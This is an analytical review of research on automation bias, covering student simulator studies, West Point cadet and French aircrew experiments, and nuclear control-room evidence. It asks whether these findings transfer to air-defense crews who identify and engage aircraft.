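# Do laboratory findings on automation bias hold for combat operators?

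## What did the laboratory find, and what would make it hold in combat?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other available information, so that the aid's errors become the operator's. Psychologists began studying it under that name in the 1990s, mostly with airline cockpits in mind. It matters for air defense because missile battery and warship crews work largely from what a computer displays, including the label that marks an aircraft as friendly or hostile, and because Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

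Most of the experiments used students or other civilians, who sat alone at a simulator for about an hour and could harm nobody. Air-defense crews are trained, work in teams, stand watch for months, and may kill or be killed. These differences might make automation bias weaker in combat than in the laboratory, but some might just as easily make it stronger.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) illustrates with examples from cars and weapons. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated recommendation or label despite contrary information. An omission error is failing to notice or act on a problem because the automation did not report it, as when a driver sees no warning light and so does not brake.

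Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. An operator can be complacent for a long time without making an error, because relying on an unchecked aid causes no errors while the aid is right. A missed fault also doesn't prove complacency, because a sensible operator checks a dependable gauge only occasionally and will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it goes wrong.

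Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. It means rejecting automated advice that should have been followed. Kahn and colleagues include a case in which bias against the automation caused the harm. In air defense, reducing one of these errors can increase the other. A crew that learns to doubt every "hostile" label will fire on fewer friendly aircraft but may let more missiles through.

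### Students in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions to people who did the same task without one. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in full what appears to be the same experiment.

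Each student sat alone in a cubicle and used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and other buttons when any of four gauges moved into a red zone. A gauge that nobody reset went back to normal after ten seconds. The session had 100 such events over eight trials, each a little over eight minutes long. For half the students, an automated aid in a corner of the screen also announced the events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, and that the other instruments were always right. The aid gave no message for six events, and for six others it recommended a response that the instruments contradicted.

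Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. (Skitka reports 65% accuracy for the aided group on these events in her discussion, but her average implies 59%, the figure Parasuraman and Manzey give in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*.) Students followed the aid's wrong recommendations 3.92 times out of six on average. Only one student never followed them, and nearly half did so five or six times.

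The aid still helped on balance. The table shows the average number of events each group handled properly. The entries for the silent and wrong-directive events are derived from Skitka's averages by subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong directive | 2.1 | about 6 |
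| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that the unaided participants did better, but this fits only the events on which the aid failed. Over the whole session, the aid gained its users about eleven events and lost them about six. Each failure lost them roughly as much as four correct announcements gained. Every event counted the same in this task, whereas a crew that shoots down a friendly airliner cannot make up for it by correctly identifying several bombers.

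Distrusting the aid did little to protect the students who used it. They believed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and they relied on it anyway. Among them, those who thought it gave wrong directives more often made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44), and those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility made more (0.66). These correlations come from a questionnaire that 39 students filled in after the session, so some may have been explaining their own scores.

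The scores don't show why a student followed a wrong directive. Either the student never looked at the gauge, which Skitka calls short-circuited analysis, or the student looked, saw the conflict and gave the computer's message more weight. A crew that does not look needs time and a reason to look, but a better view of the evidence would not help a crew that looks and discounts what it sees.

### Choosing targets with an imperfect aid

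Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, studied the problem in a simulated battlefield task instead of a cockpit. Eighteen participants had to decide which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, reused the task and describe it in detail. A map shows three enemy units, a friendly headquarters, three friendly battalions and six artillery units. Only artillery may fire, and only at an enemy within 20 kilometers. The closest pair has priority, and distance to the headquarters breaks ties. The participant has ten seconds to choose.

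Rovira and her colleagues varied what is usually called the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to recommending or taking an action. An information aid supplied data about the units and left the comparison to the participant, while three versions of a decision aid ranked or selected the engagements. The researchers also varied how often the aid was right, either 80% or 60% of the time.

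All the aids sped up decisions when they were correct. When the aids were right 80% of the time, an error reduced accuracy more with any of the three decision aids than with the information aid. At 60% reliability, errors reduced accuracy with both kinds of aid. A plausible reason for the difference at 80% is that people using an information aid must still compare the distances, so they may notice one that looks odd, whereas a recommendation lets them skip the comparison. Rovira and her colleagues concluded that designers who cannot guarantee a reliable recommendation should give users a way to inspect the underlying data.

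In the 2012 experiment, an aid improved overall accuracy even when it was sometimes wrong. The 100 young adults chose correctly about 83% of the time without help, about 94% with an aid that was always right, and 88% to 90% with one that was wrong on 40 of 200 trials. They could click a button to see the distances behind a recommendation before accepting it. Parasuraman and colleagues had picked the participants for variants of a gene that affects brain chemistry, and the group with one set of variants checked more often and did better when the advice was wrong. Single-gene explanations of behavior have often failed to replicate, so the gene may not matter. It is easier to believe that people differ widely in how readily they follow bad advice, since the flight experiment found the same spread.

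The task did not test identification, which is a large gap for air defense because mistaken shootdowns usually begin there. The map marked every enemy unit as an enemy, so participants could choose the wrong gun for a target but could not mistake a friend for a foe. The rules also gave a correct answer to anyone who measured the distances in time. The result therefore applies most directly to assigning weapons, and only by extension to identification.

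### Five effects to carry over

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed these experiments along with earlier work on monitoring. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both are problems of attention, in which people look less at the raw information or look without taking it in. They also concluded that experts and teams are susceptible and that instructions do not prevent the bias. If they are right, experience and teamwork would not make combat crews immune, but the evidence on experts came largely from pilots in simulators. Five effects are specific enough to look for outside the laboratory.

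1. Commission errors. People act on wrong recommendations even when a reliable instrument in front of them contradicts the recommendation.
2. Omission errors. People with an aid miss unannounced events that people without one catch. Only the flight experiment, with its unaided group, shows this cleanly.
3. Reduced checking of reliable aids. The steadier an aid's record, the less people verify it. At its extreme this produces the first-failure effect, an especially poor response to the first error of an aid that had always been right.
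4. A greater cost when the aid recommends an action than when it only informs. This rests on Rovira's comparison at 80% reliability, with a small sample.
5. Growth with workload. The review found complacency mainly where people had other tasks competing for their attention, as the students with the joystick did.

### Where automation enters an air-defense crew's work

When a radar detects an object, the computer turns successive detections into a track, a moving point with a position, speed, height and heading. The crew must then decide what the track is. They can use IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that recognizes friendly aircraft by querying their transponders. A missing reply does not prove hostility, since a transponder can be broken or switched off, the querying equipment can fail, and civilian aircraft do not carry the military codes. The crew can also consider whether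 the track follows an air corridor and whether it is climbing or diving. Other units may know more, and US and allied ships, aircraft and batteries share tracks and positions over a data network called Link 16. On a warship, all this information comes together in the combat information center, the compartment where the crew follows contacts and directs the ship's weapons.

Once a track has a label, the crew judges how threatening it is, assigns a weapon, obtains authority to fire if it does not already have it, and fires or holds fire. Automation can enter at any of these steps. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, traces how it spread. At first, gun crews fired at whatever threatened them. From the 1970s, a command system called Missile Minder recommended which battery should take which target. Patriot, which the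 Army fielded in the early 1980s, built part of the engagement logic into the weapon.

Hawley and colleagues reproduce the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, the operator has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts. Patriot's semi-automatic mode, in which a person gives the order to fire, is near level 5, and its automatic mode is near level 6. In both Gulf wars, crews used the automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for much deliberation.

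The operator of such a system does more supervising than operating. Hawley and colleagues group the resulting problems under decay of skill and loss of situational awareness, which means that the operator no longer keeps track of what is happening and what will happen next. The laboratory errors have clear counterparts in this job. An operator who approves an engagement because the screen shows "hostile", even though the track's height and course point to a returning friendly jet, commits a commission error. An operator who misses an incoming missile because no alert sounded, or a failure of the IFF equipment because no fault light came on, commits an omission error.

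### What has to match

External validity is the extent to which a result holds for people, settings, tasks and outcomes other than those studied. The political methodologists Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman break it into parts in *Elements of External Validity* (2023). One part is the people. Students may differ from air-defense operators in skill, selection, and how far their training has taught them to trust the equipment. Another part is the treatment, which here is the aid itself. The flight experiment's aid failed on 12 events out of 100, a rate the experimenters chose so that there would be enough failures to count. A fielded system might fail far less often, which would give its users less reason to check it, or its failures might cluster when the airspace is crowded.

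The consequences of an error also differ, since a student who missed a gauge lost nothing, while a wrong engagement may kill an allied crew. So does the setting, including the hours, the noise, the chain of command and the other people in the room. Researchers who try to narrow that gap assess a simulation's fidelity, or how closely it matches the real job. Physical fidelity refers to the equipment, functional fidelity to how the system behaves, and psychological fidelity to the thinking and pressure the job demands. A laptop program can have high psychological fidelity but low physical fidelity.

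Whether the laboratory result holds in combat depends on why the students followed the aid. If they followed it because a second task took their eyes off the gauges, anything that takes a combat operator's eyes off the raw data should have the same effect. If they followed it because they were bored and nothing was at stake, the effect may disappear in combat.

Egami and Hartman also separate the transfer of an effect's direction from the transfer of its size. The direction is the claim that operators with an aid catch fewer of its failures than they would without it, or that recommendations do more damage than information when both are wrong. The size is a number, such as the 38 percentage points between aided and unaided students on unannounced events. A designer deciding how to display a track can do a good deal with the direction alone. A commander who wants to know how many friendly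 aircraft a battery will shoot down needs the size, and more besides:

expected mistaken engagements = friendly aircraft tracked × share wrongly labeled hostile × share of wrong labels the crew acts on

The laboratory findings bear only on the last term, how often crews follow a wrong label. As an illustration, a campaign with 10,000 friendly aircraft and one wrong label per thousand would produce ten wrong labels. If crews followed them as often as the students followed wrong directives, about 65% of the time, they would fire on six or seven friendly aircraft. At a rate of 5%, they would fire on an average of one friendly aircraft in every two such campaigns. Both crews would make the same kind of error, but an army would not consider them equally safe.

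Even the direction of the effect depends on what the aid is compared with. Skitka compared people who flew with the aid to a group that flew without it. But nobody intercepts a ballistic missile manually, and Hawley and colleagues regard modern air defense as too demanding to do without automation. For many crews, the realistic alternative is a different division of work with the computer, so Rovira's comparison between kinds of aid is the more useful model.

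### Recognizing the bias in a shootdown

Incidents provide evidence from real crews facing real consequences, but investigators cannot rerun them with the computer switched off. A shootdown resembles the laboratory effect only if the aid was wrong, was silent or failed, the crew had contrary information available, and the operator followed the aid or did not check that information.

Each condition excludes something that people easily confuse with automation bias. If the automation had no fault, a mistaken shootdown may still have a psychological cause, such as scenario fulfillment, which means reading incoming information to fit an expected scenario, for instance an attack. A crew doing this can misread a correct display. If the crew had no contrary information, or could not have reached it in time, the equipment failed and vigilance would not have helped. An operator who checked the label,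 doubted it and fired on a superior's order made some other kind of mistake, or none. Friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, is therefore a much wider category than automation bias.

The condition about contrary information is the hardest to judge. In the flight experiment the gauges were always right, so a student who followed the aid against them was wrong. In combat the contrary evidence is uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "hostile" label is right 95 times in 100, odds of 19 to 1, and that the track is in a corridor used by nine in ten friendly aircraft and three in ten hostile ones. Taking the corridor into account cuts the odds that the aircraft is hostile by a factor of three, to a little over 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%. If the aircraft turned out to be friendly, a crew that weighed this and fired may have been unlucky rather than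 biased, depending on how it should have valued a friendly life against the risk of letting an attacker through. A crew that never looked at the corridor relied on the label instead of checking, even if checking would not have changed its decision.

Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the overlooked cue seem more obvious to them than it was to the operator at the screen. They mostly study disasters, and a crew that doubts a wrong label and holds its fire rarely prompts an inquiry. Shootdowns can therefore show that operators sometimes follow bad automation in combat, but not how often.

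## Do trained military people rely on automated advice as students and the public do?

Training might protect air-defense operators from automation bias by making them better at the task, so they can check the computer's judgment against their own, and by teaching them when to trust the equipment. But it can also teach crews to depend on their equipment. Few researchers have tested military people, and most of their experiments measure only part of automation bias.

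### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

The closest comparison uses a task that roughly resembles air-defense identification. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, whether a pictured airplane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They surveyed the public partly because they saw "no reason to assume" that the people who do such work would differ from everyone else. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested that assumption by giving the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the first survey, conducted in 2022, who had attended university and were no older than 25.

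Participants learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. They practiced on five pictures without a time limit and saw after each whether they had been right. They then had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten more pictures, in which some features were obscured. The first five of these still showed enough to tell which side the aircraft belonged to. The last five were harder, and some hid one feature completely.

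After answering, the participant received advice on about eight trials in nine and could then keep or change the answer. On the other trials, the first answer stood. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions said either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for this task or that it was still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random.

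The design had as many conditions with wrong advice as with right advice, so the adviser was right about half the time, no better than guessing between two options. The adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. Participants knew none of this and had only the description to judge the adviser by.

Cadets changed their answers less often than the public did, but Kahn and colleagues report two sets of figures for this. Their descriptive tables give 14% for cadets and 23% for the public. The tables count 2,072 trials for cadets and 6,254 for the public, which matches the number of trials with advice, so these figures are the share of advised trials on which the second answer differed from the first. The results text instead gives 6.5% and 11.6%, which it calls "baseline" switching without defining the term. These figures are about half of those in the tables, as if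 half of the changes had been left out of the count. Cadets changed their answers 61% as often as the public according to the tables and 56% as often according to the text, so the ratio between the groups is similar either way. The table figures are the ones to use for the actual rate of changed answers.

Only the second measure is broken down by type of adviser. By that measure, cadets changed their answers on 8.5% of trials when the adviser was well tested and on 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public's rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group.

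### How often did they follow wrong advice?

A changed answer may be an improvement. To count errors, Kahn and colleagues used only the AI advice on the five easier pictures, where participants could check it against the image. The last row of the table comes from a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI.

| AI advice on easier pictures | Cadets | Public |
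|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed the answer to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second row understate the problem because they are shares of all trials, including those on which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. The last row covers only trials with wrong advice, so it is the better measure of commission errors. However, the cadets' figure in that row is based on only 20 errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 12.1%.

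Kahn and colleagues treat the third row as a measure of algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets were as averse as the public. That figure is probably much too high for both groups. Each cadet saw five easier pictures, 1,180 in all, and received AI advice on about 44% of them, or roughly 519. The table has 516 trials, close to that total, so it seems to include those where the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice.

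The same counts allow a rougher but more useful comparison of how people responded to right and wrong advice. If half the advice was right, cadets changed their answer to match right advice on about 29 of 258 trials and to match wrong advice on 20. The public did so on about 78 of 796 trials with right advice and on 143 with wrong advice. Cadets mostly started with the right answer, so they had more chances to be misled by wrong advice than corrected by right advice, yet they still moved toward right advice more often. They seem to have checked the picture again and been able to tell whether the advice was right. Civilians seem to have been much less able to do this.

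### Better judgment or better training?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets' trust better calibrated, but concede they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that the cadets were better at the task. They identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, and since chance alone would give 50%, most of the civilians were close to guessing.

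Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Suppose that a participant is right with probability *a*, the adviser is right with probability *r*, their errors are independent, and friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common. When the two disagree,

chance that the adviser is right = *r*(1 − *a*) / [*r*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *r*)]

If participants believe the adviser is right 70% of the time (an invented figure), a civilian with 52% accuracy should expect the adviser to be right in 68% of disagreements and change the answer. A cadet with 77% accuracy should expect the adviser to be right in only 41% and keep the original answer. In general, it is better to side with whoever is more accurate. Two people with the same attitude to AI would behave differently because one was better at recognizing wings and tails. The civilian who followed wrong advice had contrary information on the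 screen but apparently could not use it, so it is hard to call that bias.

Even after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, the odds that a cadet followed wrong advice were about 0.39 times those of a civilian. But five practice pictures measure skill crudely, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the effect of skill. In the larger survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that people who got every practice picture right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, against more than 25% for those who got none right. The cadets changed theirs on 14% of trials with either kind of adviser, even though they were not perfect at the task. Skill seems to explain a good part of the difference between cadets and civilians, but not all of it.

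The remaining difference between the cadets and civilians may not come from military training. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the civilians. The cadets received a little course credit, and 45% of those contacted took part, so the participants may have been the more conscientious cadets. The three years between the surveys also matter, because people saw much more of AI and its mistakes after 2022. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognizing a wing shape does not depend on technological knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first point is right, but it concerns people's ability to do the task, and the question here is how far they trust the adviser.

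Education about AI is a weaker explanation for the cadets' resistance to wrong advice than the larger survey suggests. In that survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that the chance of changing an answer after AI advice rose from 20% among people with the least background in AI to 25% among those with somewhat more, then fell to 16% among those with the most. They interpret this as a little knowledge producing overconfidence. Cadets scored 0.41 on the index of background, against 0.25 for the young civilians, which would put them further along this curve. But background in AI had no detectable effect on errors after wrong advice once the model accounted for whether participants were cadets. If knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, the more knowledgeable participants should have made fewer errors.

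The cadets did have a different attitude. They were more enthusiastic than civilians about the uses of AI, but slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than humans. Many more civilians agreed than disagreed. The cadets may have learned this doubt at West Point, or from using chatbots, like other people their age.

### What a cadet at a keyboard leaves out

According to Defense One (2026), a news outlet that covers the US military, one of the hypotheses was that the pressures of battle would make service members more inclined to trust faulty advice. The experiment could not test that because the median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes and no one faced consequences for misidentifying an aircraft.

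The cadets were also students rather than operators. They were about 22, not yet commissioned, and trained in general soldiering rather than in identifying radar tracks. Each saw wrong AI advice on an easier picture only about once. None had worked with the aid long enough to form a habit, so their results are not evidence about reduced checking of a reliable aid or the first-failure effect. A qualified operator is more skilled than a cadet, which should reduce errors, but has also seen the system be right more often, which may increase them.

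Cadets gave more weight to a well-tested adviser, which is also only partly reassuring. This was reasonable given what they knew, but they could not tell from the adviser's description whether the advice in front of them was correct. An army likewise assures its operators that a fielded air-defense system works. Operators who respond sensibly to that assurance will trust the system more, and they will be vulnerable when it fails in a way the tests missed.

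The cadet experiment's most important omission is the case where advice arrives before a person has made a judgment. Participants had to look at the aircraft and commit to an answer before receiving any advice. An air-defense operator often sees a track with the computer's label already attached and may never form a separate opinion. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of the problem, calls automation bias weak when people never look at contrary evidence within easy reach, and strong when they know of that evidence and follow the aid anyway. The weak form is no less dangerous, since either form can lead to the same shootdown. The experiment could detect little except the strong form, because it made everyone examine the evidence first.

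This may be why the rates are so low. Skitka's students followed 65% of their aid's wrong directives, compared with an estimated 18% for the young civilians and 8% for the cadets. The tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to one cause, but one difference is that Skitka's students could act on the computer's message without looking at the gauges.

Omission errors were impossible in the cadet experiment, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. When no advice came, participants gave their one answer and moved on.

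### A human controller or an AI

In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) compared 37 French student military pilots with 37 operational pilots and navigators from fighter squadrons. The operational group had flown real close air support missions, in which aircraft attack ground targets near friendly troops.

On each trial, the participant read a description of a target and saw two satellite images of different places. One image was attributed to a human ground controller, who in real operations guides pilots to targets, and the other to an autonomous drone with AI. Both images fitted the description. The screen showed each adviser's reliability as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and the participant had five seconds to pick an image. Everyone completed 64 trials, four for each combination of reliabilities. The table shows how often participants chose the human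 controller's image.

| Stated reliability | Student pilots | Operational aircrew |
|---|---|---|
| Controller higher | 76% | 89% |
| Equal | 60% | 71% |
| AI higher | 37% | 28% |

The aircrew preferred the human adviser to an equally reliable AI, whether both were right 20% or 90% of the time. Marchand and colleagues had expected this older, experienced group to prefer the AI, partly because people working at an air base in an earlier experiment, with an average age of 36, leaned toward an automated aid as risk increased.

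The evidence that experience strengthened this preference is thin. The operational aircrew's 71% was clearly above an even split, but the students' 60% fell just short of being significantly above it (p = 0.07), and the difference between the groups also fell just short of significance (p = 0.08). The effects of age and experience are also hard to separate, because the oldest student was 28 and the youngest of the experienced group was 29. The aircrew had worked with human controllers, but none had flown with the autonomous drone, which was part of a future combat system. They may have favored a familiar colleague over an unfamiliar machine, in which case the result is little evidence of how they treat a radar warning receiver they have used for ten years.

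The pattern is clearer in the other rows of the table. Operational aircrew followed the adviser with the higher stated reliability more consistently than students did, and this difference was significant when Marchand and colleagues analyzed the two conditions together. Like the cadets, the aircrew gave weight to an adviser's credentials. But these credentials were only numbers on a screen, and people's choices can change as they gain experience with an adviser. Marchand and colleagues describe an experiment by Merritt and others in which participants first favored the automated adviser, then moved toward the human one as they worked with both.

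Marchand and colleagues conclude that automation bias was absent, but this conclusion depends on their widening the term to include a preference for an automated adviser over a human one. In the older experiments, operators decide how much of the work to leave to the machine, and the bias consists of leaving too much. In their study, operators always delegate and choose only between a human and a machine.

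The two kinds of choice make different demands on attention. An operator who receives two conflicting images knows that one must be wrong, but an operator with a single aid has to look for the conflict. If the computer labels a track hostile and the track's course suggests otherwise, the operator will notice only by checking the course. The same pilot could therefore prefer a human controller every time the controller and the computer disagree, and still accept the computer's label when it is the only advice available.

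The French experiment also had no wrong answer. Marchand and colleagues matched the two images so that each was equally likely to be chosen, and participants had no other evidence to consult, so nobody could make a commission error. The experiment shows which source aircrew would rather believe, which matters when a controller's voice contradicts a display, but it does not show how often they check the advice they receive.

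### When professionals trust the machine too little

Other evidence also suggests that professionals lean away from automated advice. *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, reproduces the abstract of a study called *Black Box Warfare*. The study built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's advice reduced the aversion.

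This is the largest of the military experiments and the one with the most realistic aid, so it deserves weight as evidence that soldiers don't simply do what the computer recommends. But it applies less well to air defense than its setting suggests. A person who doubts a recommendation to strike a building can usually take the cautious option and decline, because the building will still be there tomorrow. An air-defense operator who doubts a "hostile" label has seconds or minutes to decide, and rejecting the label can be reckless, because if it is right, holding fire may let a missile through to the people the battery protects.

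Civilian experts show the same reluctance. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared professionals who regularly make forecasts with lay people. The professionals relied less on an algorithm's advice, which made their forecasts less accurate. Logg and colleagues also found that people's preference for algorithmic advice weakened when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's.

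Together with the cadet findings, these results suggest that people who are confident in their own judgment rely less on advice, whether it is good or bad. This helps accuracy when they are more accurate than the aid, as the cadets were, and hurts accuracy when they are not, as with the forecasters. The same air-defense crew could reject a correct label on a track it has studied and accept a wrong one on a track it has not.

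### Professional pilots and the evidence they did not use

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and two colleagues set out to study professional pilots' failure to check their other instruments when using automation. Their 1998 experiment, *Automation bias: Decision making and performance in high-tech cockpits*, is one of the main reasons researchers regard experts as susceptible to automation bias. The pilots, who were used to highly automated aircraft, flew simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed or gave a false indication while other instruments showed what was really happening.

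These pilots made both omission and commission errors. From experience, they knew what the instruments meant and could have explained why a warning needs confirming, but they did not always confirm it. The experiment shows that professional experience is not enough to prevent either error, but it cannot show whether pilots do better than students because no novices flew the same flights.

Some pilots also remembered seeing cues that would have supported the automation's output but had not been present. Expertise may contribute to this because, unlike novices, experts know what normally accompanies a warning and can fill in missing cues without noticing.

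Mosier and her colleagues also told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this did not significantly affect their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often against other instruments and made fewer errors. This correlation was found after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Still, it suggests that being told by a superior that they are accountable is less effective than whatever led those pilots to check habitually.

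The pilots and the cadets can both be typical of trained people, because their experiments tested different steps. The cadets had already looked at the aircraft when the wrong advice arrived, and they were skilled enough to defend their answer. The pilots had to decide for themselves, while flying, whether to check a display. Skill at reading the evidence helps people once they are reading it, but it doesn't give them a reason to start. Professionals who have seen the automation work for years have a fairly good reason not to check it.

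Expertise should therefore reduce an air-defense operator's commission errors on tracks the operator has independently assessed. There is no good evidence that it reduces errors on other tracks or helps anyone notice what the system failed to report. The operator also needs to be able to tell a returning friendly jet from an attacker by its height, speed and course, which is a different skill from knowing the console, the firing procedure and the rules of engagement. Hawley and his colleagues warned that this kind of judgment can decay when the machine does the work, so an operator can be fully qualified on the system and still be little better than the civilians' 52% at judging a track without its label. Following the label may then be the operator's most sensible choice, even though the operator will almost never reject a wrong one.

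## Do the effects survive in realistic simulators and tasks?

The students in Skitka's study sat in a cubicle and steered a symbol with a joystick, and the cadets looked at pictures in a survey. Neither task much resembles operating an air-defense console, but only some of the differences between a task and a job matter for automation bias.

A replica of a missile battery's control van has high physical fidelity if its screens, switches and headsets match the real ones. Functional fidelity also requires that tracks fade and return, labels change as new data arrive, and IFF queries sometimes go unanswered. But researchers cannot use the replica to study automation bias if its computer always labels tracks correctly. A laptop program that sometimes labeled a track hostile while showing a course that suggested otherwise would serve better, because the operator would have to weigh the label against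 the evidence. Having to make that judgment is part of psychological fidelity.

A simple task can therefore test a mechanism if it keeps the features that drive that mechanism. For automation bias, the operator needs independent evidence to check the aid against, other work that makes checking harder, and limited time. The aid's errors must also be believable, because operators would notice an absurd one without checking.

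| Feature | Air-defense console | Students' flight task | Cadets' aircraft task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence to check | Height, speed, course, corridors, IFF replies and other units' reports, any of which may be missing or wrong | Gauges and a map that were always right | A picture with some features obscured |
| Competing work | Other tracks and radio calls, often in bursts | Constant steering | None |
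| Time limit | Seconds for a ballistic missile, often minutes for an aircraft | Ten seconds per gauge | 7 or 10 seconds per picture |
| How the aid fails | Mostly in particular conditions, such as a broken transponder or crowded airspace | On 12 events of 100 | At random, about half the time |

Skitka's students could tell whether the computer was right by looking at a gauge, but a track's course seldom gives an operator enough information to be sure. Some of the evidence may also not be independent of the computer's label. If the computer called a track hostile partly because no IFF reply came, an operator who "confirms" the label by noticing the missing reply has counted the same fact twice. Checking takes as much effort as it did in the laboratory and gives a less certain answer, so crews may check less than the students did.

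Real systems can fail in patterns, which could help crews decide what to check. When an experimenter places errors at random, participants can learn how often the aid is wrong but can't predict when. An operator who has learned from training or experience that the aid mislabels aircraft with damaged transponders can check only those tracks.

Researchers can also study the same tasks first in a cheap setting and then in an expensive one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran three large experiments in which novices did common control-room tasks, then tested the findings on formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and plant. By contrast, in the sharpest dispute over whether automation research transfers to real work, researchers had to compare students and professionals who had done quite different tasks.

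### The higher the tree, the harder it falls

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation. Each experiment measured how well people did the automated task, along with how they did when the automation unexpectedly failed, their situation awareness before the failure, or both.

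More automation was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with worse performance after a failure and poorer situation awareness. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. For example, the effect predicts that a more automated surgical navigation aid will make surgeons faster and more accurate until it errs, but that its errors will do more damage. The pooled result is much broader evidence than Rovira's 18-person study that an aid's errors do more harm when it does more of the deciding.

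For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the versions of the automation from least to most automated and compared this order with the order of the results. They measured the match with Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1, when the two orders are opposite, to +1, when they are identical. Two versions got different ranks for performance only if the difference was statistically significant. An experiment too small to detect a difference therefore scored 0, just like one in which the automation truly made no difference.

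Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. They argue that the trade-off describes simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours. They compare the results of the four experiments that included non-students with results of their own.

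### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Their main evidence is *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed operating crews worked in a full-scope simulator with a computerized procedure system, which guided them through tests of the plant's pressure relief system. The crews did the tests manually and with three increasingly automated versions of the procedure system. At some point a valve failed to close, and the researchers measured how the crews dealt with it.

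More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the failure or change their workload. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. In the slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) date what appears to be the same experiment to 2002 and describe an earlier one in a French simulator. Automated procedures in that earlier experiment made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on performance after failures, situation awareness or workload. But its participants were mostly engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

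The table below gives Kendall's tau for the two nuclear experiments and the four that Onnasch and colleagues pooled. A dash means Jamieson and Skraaning list no result.

| People and simulator | Routine performance | Performance after a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their specialty, routing drones | −0.82 | – | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, futuristic task | 0 | – | 0 |
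| Air traffic controllers, medium-fidelity simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots, full-scope simulator | 1 | – | – |
| Mostly engineers, French nuclear simulator | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Licensed nuclear crews, full-scope simulator | 0 | – | 1 |

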